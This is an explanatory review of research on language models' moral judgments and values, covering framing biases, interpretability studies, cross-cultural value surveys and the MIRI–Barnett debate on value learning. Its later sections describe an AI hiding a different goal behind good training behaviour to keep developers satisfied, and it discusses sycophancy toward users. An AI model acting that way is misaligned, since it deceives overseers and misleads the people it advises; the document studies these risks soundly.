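*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on current models. Huang tested ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models on 20 established moral dilemmas, running some models at several reasoning settings, for a total of 23 configurations and 1.35 million trials. A model that answers "yes" to "do you approve?" should answer "no" to "do you oppose?". When it doesn't, the cause could be the word "yes" or "no", the order of the options, or a tendency to affirm whatever the question proposes. Huang varied these factors separately.

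In each dilemma, one course of action breaks a moral rule or accepts a harm for the greater good. Let p₊ be the probability that the model backs this course when backing it means answering "yes", and p₋ the probability when it means answering "no". Then

z = p₊ + p₋ − 1

b = p₊ − p₋

z estimates the model's stance and b the pull of the answer word, both on a scale from −1 to 1. Take invented values of p₊ = 0.2 and p₋ = 0.9. The stance is 0.1, close to undecided, while the pull is −0.7, strongly towards "no". Someone who asked only whether the model approves would conclude that it rejects the course of action, and someone who asked only whether it opposes would conclude the reverse.

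Every configuration showed at least one bias of this kind. Some of the small ones may be due to chance, since Huang did not adjust for the number of comparisons, but the large ones are not. With reasoning switched off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a bias of −0.70 towards "no" and another of −0.21 towards the option printed last. GPT-5.6-Luna, a newer model, had almost no preference for either word, so an evaluator who only reversed the question would have ranked it among the best. But when Huang replaced the words with neutral labels and balanced everything else, it still favoured the affirmative verdict by 0.42, the largest such effect in the study.

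Formatting and option labels still influence the moral answers of 2026 models. Without reasoning, Claude Opus 5 was influenced by word, position and label at once. At its maximum reasoning setting, all these effects were small. More reasoning generally reduced the largest biases but left some in place, and models on low reasoning settings often did no reasoning.

These biases are compatible with the models having stable moral views. They were largest on dilemmas where a model was nearly undecided and almost vanished where it had a firm stance. When Huang let the models state a decision in their own words and had other models classify it, 97.5% of 23,035 answers took a clear side, and the two families of classifiers never assigned an answer to opposite sides. The stances also agreed well with separate numerical ratings (a median correlation of 0.87). So part of the instability comes from forcing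 a judgement into "yes" or "no". The instability still matters when software needs a yes or a no to decide whether to release a payment, and when people seek advice, which is often about close cases.

Irrelevant stories can also shift moral answers, at least in small models. Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, put short emotional anecdotes, such as one about a foul smell, in front of moral questions. When one option was clearly better, unpleasant anecdotes lowered Llama-3.2-3B's probability of choosing it by over 30% on average. Pleasant and neutral anecdotes also lowered it, so extra text of any kind seems to disrupt that model's answers. GPT-4.1, the largest of the four models tested, mostly showed no significant change when it judged other people's conduct. These results don't establish that the strongest 2026 models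 are vulnerable to such anecdotes.

A model's moral judgment may depend more on who tells the story than on how it is formatted. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) found four models fairly robust to surface noise but highly sensitive to changes in point of view. Some sensitivity to point of view is reasonable, since a narrator may leave things out. But if the facts are the same, the judgment of who is to blame should not depend on which person in the dispute describes them.

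Users can also put pressure on a model by disagreeing with it. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, attribute the problem to training that encourages models to match users' beliefs, which can lead to sycophancy, or pleasing people at the expense of the truth. The daughter gives the model a reason to change its advice if she replies that her father has left the gas on twice this week, but not if she only replies, "I think you're wrong". A fair test should include both replies and push the model towards each moral option in turn. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026) did this by adding cues that favoured one option and then the other, and found that some cues worked better in one direction and others backfired. Huang's trials used single questions without a user who objects, so they don't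 measure how readily 2026 models give in.

### Finding the facts that matter

Substitution tests present short cases in which almost every detail is there for a reason. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2026) argues that such cases spare the model much of the work of finding what is morally relevant. The paper reports two experiments with six models from 2024 and early 2025. In the first, the models answered questions about 12 vignettes from earlier studies, identifying the morally relevant features, weighting them, giving reasons, reaching a conclusion and listing what further information would help. Twenty-two lay people answered the same questions for three vignettes each, and the researchers kept the best human answer to each vignette. Another 590 people then compared answers in pairs.

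The second experiment used 12 new vignettes based on unpublished stories. Kilov and colleagues had GPT-4o remove morally loaded language so that the wording didn't distinguish relevant facts from irrelevant ones. They recruited 22 lay people and 12 professional philosophers to respond to the vignettes, and 586 people to judge the answers.

The table gives the scores for identifying the relevant features. A score β is the log-odds that judges prefer the model's answer to the lay person's, so the probability is 1/(1 + e^−β). Judges would prefer GPT-4o's answer (β = 0.33) in about 58% of comparisons and Claude's (β = −0.35) in about 41%.

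| Model | Published vignettes | New vignettes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +0.33 | no significant difference |
| o1 | +0.24 | no significant difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | +0.17 | −0.14 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | +0.14 | −0.35 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | no significant difference | −0.21 |
| Llama 3.3 | no significant difference | no significant difference |

On the published vignettes, no model did significantly worse than lay people on any of the five tasks. On the new ones, three of the six did worse at identifying the relevant features, and two of those also did worse at weighting them. None differed significantly from lay people in giving reasons or drawing conclusions. Kilov and colleagues conclude that ready-made cases make models look more competent than they are, because models struggle to identify the relevant features.

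The direction of the result is plausible, but its cause is less certain. The new vignettes were noisier and absent from the training data, so memorisation could explain part of the earlier advantage. Each experiment also scored the models against different human answers, and better human answers would lower every model's score. The philosophers did no better than the lay people, perhaps because they have no special skill at this or because lay judges don't recognise it. The six models are now old, so the experiments are more useful for designing tests than for judging what current systems can do.

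### The case against scoring verdicts

In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, three members of the same team, surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluate the moral competence of language models. All but one scored verdicts, and 75% compared them with a reference standard such as the majority view of paid annotators. Only 48% asked models for justifications. The three judged that only one paper gave a model raw information from which it had to pick out the relevant details.

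Their main objection to this practice is that reasonable people disagree about most complex moral questions, so there is no correct verdict to compare a model's answer with. Taking a vote doesn't solve the problem, because majority views can contradict each other. Suppose three annotators consider whether the father's refusal to leave his house should stand. The first thinks that he is mentally capable and that a capable person's refusal should always stand, so she says yes. The second agrees that he is capable but thinks a refusal can be overridden when the danger is great enough, so he says no. The third agrees that a capable person's refusal should always stand but thinks the father is no longer capable, so she also says no. Two of the three think he is capable, two think a capable person's refusal should always stand, and two think his refusal should not stand. A model that reproduced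 all three majority views would get a perfect score even though the views are inconsistent.

Snoswell and colleagues propose testing whether a model is reasonable, meaning that its verdicts fall within an acceptable range, it justifies them adequately, it treats similar cases alike, and its mistakes are understandable. The justifications should also be true accounts of what produced the verdicts, which none of the 69 papers checked.

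The argument is strong for cases like the father's, but verdicts still matter. If the model approves of emptying his account against his will, an elegant justification doesn't help him. The proposal still requires someone to decide which verdicts are acceptable, and for clear cases that amounts to writing an answer key. It would be sensible to keep scoring verdicts where almost everyone agrees, and to score reasons and consistency elsewhere.

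Scoring reasons is also difficult. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026), a more optimistic paper by one of the three, re-examined MoReBench, a benchmark that scores essays about moral dilemmas against lists of considerations written by philosophers. On a sample of 100 cases, essays by three frontier models covered 68% to 72% of the philosophers' lists. When Zhu and Lazar instead asked the models to write such lists themselves, the models' lists covered 84% to 89%. They also found faults in the philosophers' lists. For example, 44% broke the benchmark's rule that criteria should be general.

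This result is good evidence that a model's essay can omit considerations the model can identify. It is weaker evidence of moral reasoning, because Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters scored 81% on the same task, barely below the frontier models. Its essays covered only 54% of the considerations. Either a small model can identify nearly everything that philosophers find relevant, or a long list of standard concerns is enough to score well. In both cases, the task shows little about which considerations determine a model's verdict.

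### Moral concepts inside the model

Interpretability research, which studies the computations inside a model, can approach that question directly. When a model reads a text, each of its layers represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations. Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, looked for the five concerns of Moral Foundations Theory in the activations of 14 open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. To find care, for example, they averaged the activations h for scenarios about care and subtracted the average for other scenarios. The result is a direction v. They could then add a multiple of v while the model was answering:

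h′ = h + αv

A positive α made the model's answers to a moral questionnaire put more weight on care, and a negative α made them put less weight on it. The effect was close to linear in 68 of the 70 combinations of model and moral concern. Models that had only been pretrained already had the directions, which fits the view that models learn about values mainly by predicting text.

The experiment shows that these directions can influence moral answers, but not that the model normally relies on them. The directions were also imprecise in some models. On real Reddit posts, the weakest ones distinguished a moral concern from ordinary social norms only a little better than guessing.

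In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) ran the complementary test of removing components. They studied 14 open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, using 227 pairs of short phrases such as comforting and mocking a crying child. They copied the output of individual attention heads, the parts of a model that bring in information from earlier words, from one phrase in a pair to the other and measured how much the verdict changed. They used this method to identify ten heads in each model that matter for moral verdicts. On 400 scenarios from the ETHICS dataset, removing these heads reduced the difference between the model's responses to acceptable and unacceptable conduct by 37% to 39%, compared with 1% to 3% for ten random heads.

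Those heads contributed just as much when the model judged whether a remark was rude or a shortcut was risky, so they were not specific to moral judgment. Liga and colleagues also examined internal features that seemed to represent morality, and found that most of these features detected the word "morally" in the prompt. Someone who labelled them by looking only at moral prompts would have mistaken them for representations of morality.

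The models did represent what kind of standard was involved. Given a few examples, they favoured the same standard as the human annotators for 81% to 92% of phrases. But this information had little effect on their verdicts. When the researchers removed it from eight of the smaller models, the preference for the morally better version fell by 2% to 11% in seven of them.

These models may still make real moral judgements. Psychologists disagree about whether people have a separate capacity for moral judgement or a general one that also covers manners and prudence, and a model with a general capacity could respond to the right facts. The removal experiments are evidence that the models' verdicts depend on an internal evaluation of the conduct described, and they are better evidence than the models' fluent explanations. The experiments don't show whether this evaluation responds to consent itself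 or only to words that usually accompany it, or whether commercial models work the same way.

### Are people any better?

Human moral judgements also depend on framing. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) cites experiments in which people's judgements shifted with the order of the scenarios and the wording of the question. Shaw and colleagues review other studies suggesting that people are more helpful when they can smell cinnamon rolls and less helpful near a noisy lawnmower, though critics dispute the validity of such experiments. People would therefore not count as morally competent if competence required perfect consistency.

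This reply shows that models needn't be entirely unaffected by irrelevant details, but not that they are as reliable as people. Huang notes that Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) found a yes–no bias in models that was far greater than human sensitivity to framing. The consequences of bias also differ. Ten doctors who advise the daughter have different biases and can correct each other, whereas ten copies of one model have the same bias and will tend to make the same mistake. A shared bias is also easier to exploit, since anyone who discovers which wording produces approval can use it repeatedly.

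On the other hand, a model's framing effects are much easier to correct than a judge's. We can ask a model the same question in eight formats within seconds and average the answers, which largely cancels out the effects of order and labels. This wouldn't work with a judge, because she would remember her first answer. But averaging doesn't help when a model overlooks the father's refusal in every format.

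## Whose values models know, and which they express

People disagree about how much weight the father's refusal deserves, and about whether grown children should be able to overrule a parent who is no longer safe at home. A model can take a side in this dispute, and it can also predict which side other people will take. Studies often fail to separate these two abilities, because they give a model a survey written for people and compare its answers with those of people in a particular country.

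In an invented example, 30% of people in country A and 80% in country B would let the children overrule the parent. A company is choosing between two models for use in country B. When asked for its own view, Model 1 says no, which is a minority view in B, but it predicts that 32% of people in A and 78% in B would say yes. Model 2 says yes, as most people in B do, but it predicts 75% for both countries and so misses the difference between them. A survey that recorded only the models' own answers would rank Model 2 first, even though Model 1 predicts the views of both populations more accurately.

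The two abilities also need different standards, because a prediction about country A's values is right or wrong as a matter of fact, while judging the values a model itself expresses requires first deciding whose values it ought to express.

### The study of 106 models

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, studied the orientations that models express. (They are a different team from the one behind ValueDCG.) They compared 106 models with about 95,000 people who answered the World Values Survey between 2017 and 2022, as follows:

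1. They took 242 questions from the survey and had five language models vote on which of Schwartz's ten values each question bears on.
2. They converted each answer to a number from 0 to 1 and averaged the numbers for each value. This turned every respondent into a point in a space with ten dimensions.
3. They put the same questions to each model against 625 imagined backgrounds, which combine five levels each of economic pressure, social norms, community risk and social hierarchy (5⁴ = 625). That makes 242 × 625 = 151,250 queries per model, or roughly 150,000.
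4. They treated each model's results as a cloud of points and measured how far it lay from the clouds of different national groups.

For the last step they used the 2-Wasserstein distance. Picture each cloud as a heap of sand, and let the cost of moving a grain be the square of the distance it travels. The 2-Wasserstein distance is the square root of the lowest average cost of rearranging one heap into the other. If both clouds are normal distributions, with means μₘ and μₕ and covariance matrices Σₘ and Σₕ for the model and the humans, there is an exact formula:

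W₂² = ‖μₘ − μₕ‖² + Tr(Σₘ + Σₕ − 2(Σₘ^½ Σₕ Σₘ^½)^½)

The first term is the squared distance between the centres of the clouds, and the rest measures how much the clouds differ in size and shape. With a single value instead of ten, the formula reduces to (μₘ − μₕ)² + (σₘ − σₕ)², where σ is the standard deviation. For example, if a country averages 0.5 on tradition with a standard deviation of 0.2, and a model averages 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.1, then W₂² = 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.10. The distance W₂ is about 0.32, and the difference in means accounts for 90% of W₂².

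The two most dissimilar national groups in the survey are 0.484 apart. Most of the models are further than that from even the country they most resemble. About 91.9% of the squared distance comes from the difference in means, so the models differ from the national groups mainly in their average answers. Their answers also vary little, with 11 of 21 representative models varying less than any national group. Zhang and colleagues conclude that models have a value system of their own, which training has condensed into a narrow core. They also sorted the human respondents into five types. Nine of the twelve models they list as closed-source are closest to the rarest type, which makes up 10.5% of respondents and scores high on stimulation, power and self-direction.

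### How much the distances prove

Countries are averages, and averaging removes most of the differences between people, so a model can be further from every country than any two countries are from each other and still be no more unusual than many people. The centre of the rarest human type is 0.691 from the global mean, compared with 0.608 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.536 for Doubao 1.5, a model from ByteDance. A tenth of humanity is therefore typically about as unusual as these two models or more so. Averaging doesn't explain all the results, though, because the closed-source models average 0.984, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 1.505, is more than twice as far from the global mean as the centre of the rarest human type.

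The comparison of variation is weaker, because a national cloud shows how much people differ from each other, while a model's cloud shows how much one system's answers change with the background. A woman who answered the survey 625 times would probably vary less than her country does, but that wouldn't show that her values had crystallised. The low variation does matter if a researcher uses one model to represent a population, or if millions of people take advice from it. Some of the shift in the mean may also come from the backgrounds, because the human respondents weren't asked to imagine an economic crisis or a demanding superior.

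The study may also have matched some survey questions to the wrong values. All five voting models assigned the question of how important friends are in one's life to stimulation and conformity, although benevolence is the obvious choice on Schwartz's definitions. The same assignment applies to people and models, so such a mistake doesn't create a difference between them, but it can mislabel one. The study is therefore better evidence that models answer differently from most people than that they care more about stimulation.

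Part of the argument for a stable core uses a task unrelated to values. Zhang and colleagues describe two tendencies, "swing" (answers that fluctuate) and "rigidity" (a pull back towards the same position despite correction). To illustrate them, they had GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 predict which emoji belonged with a tweet, five times per tweet. The answers differed between runs on more than half the tweets. Zhang and colleagues then subtracted accuracy from consistency (the share of runs that gave the most frequent answer) and got gaps of 0.39 and 0.53. But a stranger's emoji is hard to guess, and repeated wrong guesses show poor prediction rather than commitment to a position. The task also didn't test whether the models would change their answers when corrected.

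Their experiments on changing values also suggest that models' values aren't rigid, at least in small models. They tried to shift each of the ten values in a Llama model with 3 billion parameters and a Qwen model with 7 billion. On a second dataset, which they used to check their predictions, changing the prompt was enough to shift the value in 17 of the 20 combinations of model and value. The exceptions included tradition in both models.

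### Whether survey answers are stable

A model's survey answers are weak evidence of its values if they change with the format of the questions. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested this on five leading models of the time, using 180 opinion questions with human answers from 15 countries. They reversed the order of the answer options and asked for an option's number instead of its text. The resulting shifts were often larger than the standard deviation between the countries, which was 0.114.

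They also looked for values that models reveal without stating them. GPT-4o rewrote job applicants' cover letters in contrasting styles, such as individualist and collectivist, and the models rated their preference between the versions. When the models had to give a reason before rating, their apparent preference between long-term and short-term orientation changed greatly (an effect of 0.77), but their apparent preference about hierarchy hardly changed (0.015).

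Mazeika and colleagues had claimed that GPT-4o values lives in some countries above lives in others. When Khan and colleagues offered the model four options, none of them neutral, it ranked the countries. When they added "no preference", it chose that every time. This undermines the claim that the ranking is a deep conviction. The ranking can still do harm, because a system that allocates scarce places may have no neutral option, and then a slight tendency decides who gets a place.

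Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, put a number on the problem. For each model and question, they divided the noise by the differences they were trying to measure:

NSR = (σ_seed + σ_prompt) / σ_culture

σ_seed is the variation between repeated runs of one prompt, σ_prompt is the variation between 30 wordings of the instructions, and σ_culture is the spread between the average answers of different models. Above 1, the noise exceeds the differences between models. This happened in 49 of 117 cases (42%), and for GPT-4o on 6 of 10 questions.

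Nguyen and Ahmad then placed the models on the Inglehart–Welzel map, which arranges countries by how traditional or secular they are and by whether people put survival or self-expression first. Switching between neutral, friendly and combative tones moved Mistral-7B by as much as 2.4 units, which is comparable to the distance between countries. Yet all ten models that answered enough questions to be placed, including those from China, fell in the self-expression half.

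So a model's answers are a fairly reliable guide to its general direction but not to its exact position. The same probably holds for the 106-model study, because averaging over 625 backgrounds removes much of the random noise but not a bias that all the prompts share, such as a tendency to agree with any proposed statement.

### Conversations and everyday dilemmas

People rarely ask a chatbot to fill in a questionnaire, so some researchers measure values on more realistic material. *Value Portrait* (Han, Choi and colleagues, 2025) pairs questions from real chatbot conversations, advice forums and advice columns with responses. Human raters said how closely each response matched their own thinking, and also completed standard values questionnaires. If people who care about security tend to agree with a response, that response counts as expressing security. This avoids having a model or an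 annotator decide which values a text expresses.

Across 44 models, Han and colleagues found high scores for benevolence, security and self-direction, and low scores for tradition, power and achievement. The 106-model study may be consistent with the low score for power, even though most of its closed-source models came closest to a human type that scores high on power. Only one of the models it lists individually has power among its own top three values, so the resemblance to that type must rest mostly on other values.

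Chen, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Growth First, Care Second?*, had GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Gemini 2.5 Flash choose between two options in 5,728 real dilemmas from Reddit, such as moving to a city or staying in a small town. GPT-4o named the main value behind each option (here fulfilment and stability), and the researchers grouped the 2,288 resulting values under four headings. They scored each heading i by its average winning rate against the other three:

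Rᵢ = (Rᵢⱼ + Rᵢₖ + Rᵢₗ) / 3

Rᵢⱼ is the share of dilemmas between values i and j in which the model chose the option that supports i. "Benevolence and connection" had the lowest rate in all three models, and "exploration and growth" beat it in every forum. Reversing the order of the options left about 92.5% of the choices unchanged, so order explains little of this pattern.

Benevolence is therefore near the top in *Value Portrait* and at the bottom on Reddit. Both results can be true, because a model may agree with kind responses when it has nothing to give up and still choose something else when kindness requires a sacrifice. The category on Reddit is also broader than Schwartz's, since it includes commitment and loyalty. Staying with an unreliable friend counts as connection, for example, but people who post about such a friend often describe the friendship in a way that makes leaving look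 wise.

Chen and colleagues did not compare the models' choices with people's choices in the same dilemmas, so a low winning rate for care could reflect the dilemmas rather than a bias against it. They do have evidence that the models' orientation depends on context, since security won more often and growth less often in the women's forum than in the careers forum. A description of a model as "benevolent" should therefore include what the model was doing at the time.

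### Predicting what groups think

Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, come closest to testing the two abilities separately. They asked four models 101 questions from the World Values Survey, covering 13 countries and 7 languages, and varied how the prompt indicated the country. One prompt was only translated into the local language. Another mentioned that the user came from the country, a third told the model to answer as a person from there, and the last asked it to predict how such a person would answer.

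The table shows how much closer each prompt brought the model's answers to those of the country's people, compared with its default answers in English. Distances run from 0 to 1, and a negative number means the answers moved farther away.

| Model | Local language only | User's country | Role-play | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
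| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Asking for a prediction worked best for three of the four models. GPT-5.4's predictions were closer than its role-play for every combination of country and language. It evidently has information about these populations that it doesn't use when it answers for itself, so its own answers understate its knowledge. Prompting the models in a country's language mostly didn't help.

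GPT-5.4's average distance fell by about a fifth, from 0.343 to 0.270. The improvements look small, but part of the remaining distance reflects disagreement among people, not errors by the model. Each model gave a single answer to each question, while the human answers form a distribution. If 60% of a country says yes and 40% says no, even the best single answer is 0.4 away.

Accuracy varied by subject and by country. The models improved most on religion, gender roles and work, and did poorly on trust in institutions and on democracy. Three of the four models gained most for Jordan, and gains were also large for Egypt, India, China, Kenya and Colombia. A model has more room to improve when its default answers are far from a population's, so these gains don't mean that the models know these countries best. By contrast, Qu and Wang found in 2024 that accuracy on the World Values Survey was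 much lower for non-Western populations who don't speak English, according to *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026).

A model's own values can also distort how it describes other people's. Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent*, examined summaries that a 2021 version of GPT-3 wrote of laws, speeches and philosophical works. GPT-3 presented Australia's firearms policy as a threat to liberty and turned a humanitarian appeal by Angela Merkel into a case for controlling immigration. It altered United Nations documents less, perhaps because their drafters had already negotiated wording that many cultures could accept. GPT-3 had almost no post-training and is far weaker than current models, so these cases illustrate the failure but don't show how common it is now.

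### Predicting individuals

A country's average is of limited use to the daughter, who needs to know what her father wants. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026) tested how well models predicted individual respondents' answers to 42 questions in the European Social Survey. Within a country, the average correlation between predicted and actual answers was 0.027, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. A simple regression on age, gender, education, income and political leaning reached a median of 0.210. For social values, the models' average correlation was slightly below zero in all four versions of the experiment.

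The researchers fitted the regression to the same answers they tested it on, which gave it an advantage. Even so, the models missed most of what can be predicted from five ordinary facts about a person. Those facts predict little, since a correlation of 0.21 accounts for about 4% of the variation in people's answers (0.21² ≈ 0.04). Age, income and politics don't explain most of the differences between people in the same country, so even a model that guessed better would be no substitute for asking the father.

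Models nevertheless treat such facts as highly informative. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) compared simulated answers with the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans. Political views explained about 10% of the variation in real respondents' attitudes to gender roles, but 60% to 69% of the variation in the models' answers. For confidence in banks, they explained about 1.5% of the variation among real respondents and 67% in one simulation. Han and colleagues found a similar stereotype in GPT-4o, which attributed more conformity and tradition to men than to women, although the human data showed hardly any difference.

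Other researchers complain that models flatten people, making them all sound alike. This looks like the opposite fault, but the two go together. Let B be the variation between groups and W the variation within them. The share that group membership explains is then

B / (B + W)

Suppose that among real people the variation between groups (B) is 1 and the variation within groups (W) is 9, so differences between groups make up 10% of the total. If a model gets those differences right but shrinks the variation within groups to 0.5, their share rises to 1/1.5, or 67%. The conservatives it simulates would then sound much more like the average conservative, and politics would seem to explain far more of their opinions than it does in real people.

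Post-training may be one cause of the shrinkage. *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, which covers 12 countries, describes a "consensus collapse" in which fine-tuning for alignment reduces the spread of a model's answers. Adding demographic details to the prompt may not restore it. *Alignment by Stereotyping* (2026) starts from the hypothesis that such details bring answers closer to the group's average but obscure the differences among its members.

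### What a model should do when people disagree

A model that predicted everyone's values perfectly would still need a policy for what to tell the daughter. Researchers call this the problem of pluralistic alignment, and developers have at least three options.

The model could present the main views and leave the decision to her. She would hear why many people think a capable adult may live dangerously if he wants to, and why others think his children should have a say. This treats her as someone who can make up her own mind, and it keeps one company's opinion from spreading to millions of families. But she came for advice and may leave without any. Someone also has to choose which views to include, which brings the developer's own values back in. And presenting both sides isn't an option for an agent that has to either file the petition or not.

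Adapting to the user produces advice she is more likely to find useful. It works reasonably well if she has said what matters to her, but badly if the model infers her values from her nationality. When the prompt mentioned the user's country, GPT-5.4's answers differed from its English default by 0.166 on average but were only 0.007 closer to that country's. Wedgwood and colleagues take no position on whether the answers should change at all. Adaptation also favours the user over other people her decision affects. Her father stands to lose control of his affairs and isn't part of the conversation, so a model that adopts her priorities would give her arguments for what she already wanted to do.

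Matching the population means reproducing the spread of opinion. If 70% of people would side with the father, the model sides with him in 70% of conversations. Researchers need this to simulate a survey, although the results above suggest that current models do it poorly. But when a model gives advice this way, two women with identical problems can get opposite answers. Giving everyone the majority's answer would avoid that, but then the other 30% would never hear their view from the model. Under either approach, someone has to choose whether the model should match the opinions of the user's town, her country or the world, and the model will reproduce the prejudices of whichever population is chosen.

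A sensible model would combine these policies according to the question. It would ask the daughter what she is afraid of and what her father has said, explain where reasonable people differ, and report what most people think only if she wants to know. It wouldn't let her preferences settle whether his consent matters. But the model must then judge which questions people can reasonably disagree about, and people disagree about that too.

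## Whether knowing human values makes it easier to build a system that holds them

A model could know exactly what the daughter's father wants and still not work towards it. A system holds a value if the value is one of its goals, meaning that it chooses actions by how well they serve that value. Researchers disagree about how much a model's knowledge of human values helps developers build such a system. In the best-known dispute, which began in 2023, Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, disagreed with Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI is a non-profit that was studying the dangers of very capable AI long before ChatGPT.

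### The older argument

Many cultures have stories about wishes that come true exactly as worded, to the wisher's regret. Schneier on Security's *AIs as Modern Genies* describes these stories as about the gap between the stated wish and the intended one. Yudkowsky illustrated this gap with a thought experiment in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* in 2007. Your mother is trapped in a burning building, and you own an "Outcome Pump", a device that makes any outcome you specify more probable. It doesn't understand English, so you specify that your mother should be as far as possible from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and hurls her body into the air. If you rule out explosions, she falls from a window and breaks her neck. Each correction excludes only one disaster, because you asked only for distance but also care about her life, her health, her state of mind and even the family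 dog. Yudkowsky concludes that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality".

*The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) applies this point to AI. The goal of curing cancer without harming the patient doesn't rule out stealing resources or kidnapping other people for experiments. A system might work out that its designers wouldn't want this, but that alone gives it no reason to stop. Soares compares such a system to people who learn that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction and still use contraceptives.

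Bensinger similarly argued in 2013 that a system could understand the instruction "be friendly" and still have other goals. He was responding to people who thought safety would require no special effort, because an AI that couldn't understand the instruction would be too stupid to be dangerous and one that could understand it would obey. He added that developers have to give an AI its goals while it is still primitive, so they can't ask the superintelligence it will become what those goals should be.

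The argument has three premises:

1. Human values are complex. No short formula captures them, and leaving out one of them can ruin the result.
2. A sufficiently capable system will learn them anyway, since people are part of the world it has to predict.
3. Learning them does not make the system pursue them.

A standard model of decision-making makes the third premise precise. An agent picks the action a with the highest expected utility:

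EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) · U(o)

P(o | a) is the agent's estimate of how likely outcome o is if it takes action a, and U(o) is how highly it ranks that outcome. Facts about human values can improve P without changing U. For example, they can help the agent predict that a father will be furious if somebody sells his house. A con artist can likewise be very good at predicting how people will react without sharing their values. When MIRI's researchers say that a system doesn't "care", they mean that human values are missing from U, not that the system lacks feelings.

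A language model that answers moral questions well therefore confirms the second premise but does not refute the other two. The record contradicts the claim, sometimes made by MIRI's critics, that MIRI expected AI to misunderstand people. In the *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* (2012), Hibbard observed that Yudkowsky's proposal for a safe AI assumed that a machine could learn human values. Hibbard was more worried about an AI that knew its wealthy owners' values perfectly and helped them dominate everyone else.

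### What Barnett claimed

Barnett agrees that MIRI never expected AI to fail to understand values. His argument is about value identification, which means obtaining a usable function or procedure that tells good outcomes from bad ones. A system that merely understands values might lie about them or stay silent, and then its developers would have nothing they could use. The argument runs as follows:

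1. MIRI treated value identification as a hard problem, separate from the problem of making a system pursue the values identified.
2. GPT-4 can tell good outcomes from bad ones nearly as well as an ordinary person, and it states its verdicts openly when asked. It also generally does what users mean, even when their literal words would permit something else.
3. A successor that handles images as well as text could therefore serve as an adequate "human value function", where adequate means about as good as a human.
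4. So value identification has turned out to be easier than MIRI suggested, and MIRI should be more optimistic about alignment than it was.

Barnett doesn't claim that GPT-4 cares about human values, or that value identification is completely solved.

The historical claim in step 1 is well supported. Soares describes human preferences as "complex, multi-faceted, and often contradictory" and says that safely extracting them from a model of a person is not easy. Soares and Fallenstein's *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* gave value specification its own section in MIRI's research agenda, next to the sections on building reliable and error-tolerant agents. MIRI's *New report* (2015) presented the paper on value learning as the last of six that set out this agenda.

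But MIRI never considered value identification the main difficulty. In his reply to Barnett, Soares estimated that choosing a goal worth pursuing is less than 20% of the problem, and that most of the rest is getting an AI to pursue any chosen goal at all. So even if Barnett is right about value identification, MIRI would have reason to be only slightly more optimistic.

### Whether training corrects goals as it corrects beliefs

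MIRI's side replied that failed predictions expose a system's false beliefs but not its bad goals. A system that is wrong about chemistry will make bad predictions, and similar mistakes will hurt it in other subjects. But a system with bad goals can predict just as well as one with good goals. Suppose developers train an AI to maximise the amount of diamond in the world, but it ends up with the goal of calculating digits of pi. If it works out that producing diamonds is the best way to keep its developers happy for now, it will produce diamonds, and its training record will look the same as that of an AI with the intended goal.

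One objection is that training can penalise bad goals too. Developers decide what to reward, and if half of the training examples reward considerate behaviour, an inconsiderate model loses as much reward as an ignorant one. Developers can also make the rewards more precise over time. For example, once a model has learned never to lie, they can penalise it for telling the truth in the rare cases where lying is right.

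The objection holds wherever two goals lead to different behaviour during training, but the pi example is designed so that they lead to the same behaviour. In practice, what matters is how many different goals fit the training data equally well, and which of them training tends to produce. For example, a model whose goal is the father's welfare and one whose goal is his daughter's approval will give the same advice whenever she can recognise good advice. Training can distinguish them only through cases where bad advice would please her, and only if the raters notice that the advice is bad.

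Some of Barnett's supporters also question whether the distinction between P and U applies to language models. A chatbot produces the same text whether it is predicting what a helpful assistant would write or being helpful, so they ask what evidence shows that the model only predicts human preferences and doesn't have them. This is a fair challenge, because a claim about hidden goals is empty if no observation could count against it. But helpful text doesn't establish that the model has good goals either. A model can represent a standard and hardly use it, as the small models that Liga and colleagues studied did.

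In a more careful version of MIRI's position, current models care about human preferences in some workable sense, and the question is whether they do so robustly. A robust goal would have no competing goals, such as pleasing the rater, would carry over correctly to new situations, and would survive when the system searches much harder for ways to achieve it. On this view, a chatbot's good behaviour is real but limited evidence of robustness, because chatbots are rarely tested under that kind of search.

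### Phoning a friend

A programmer can write a line of code that asks GPT-4 what is good. MIRI's side replied that she could just as easily write one that dials a random phone number and asks whoever picks up. Decent human judges have always been available, but that has never solved the problem of building a machine that works towards what they approve of.

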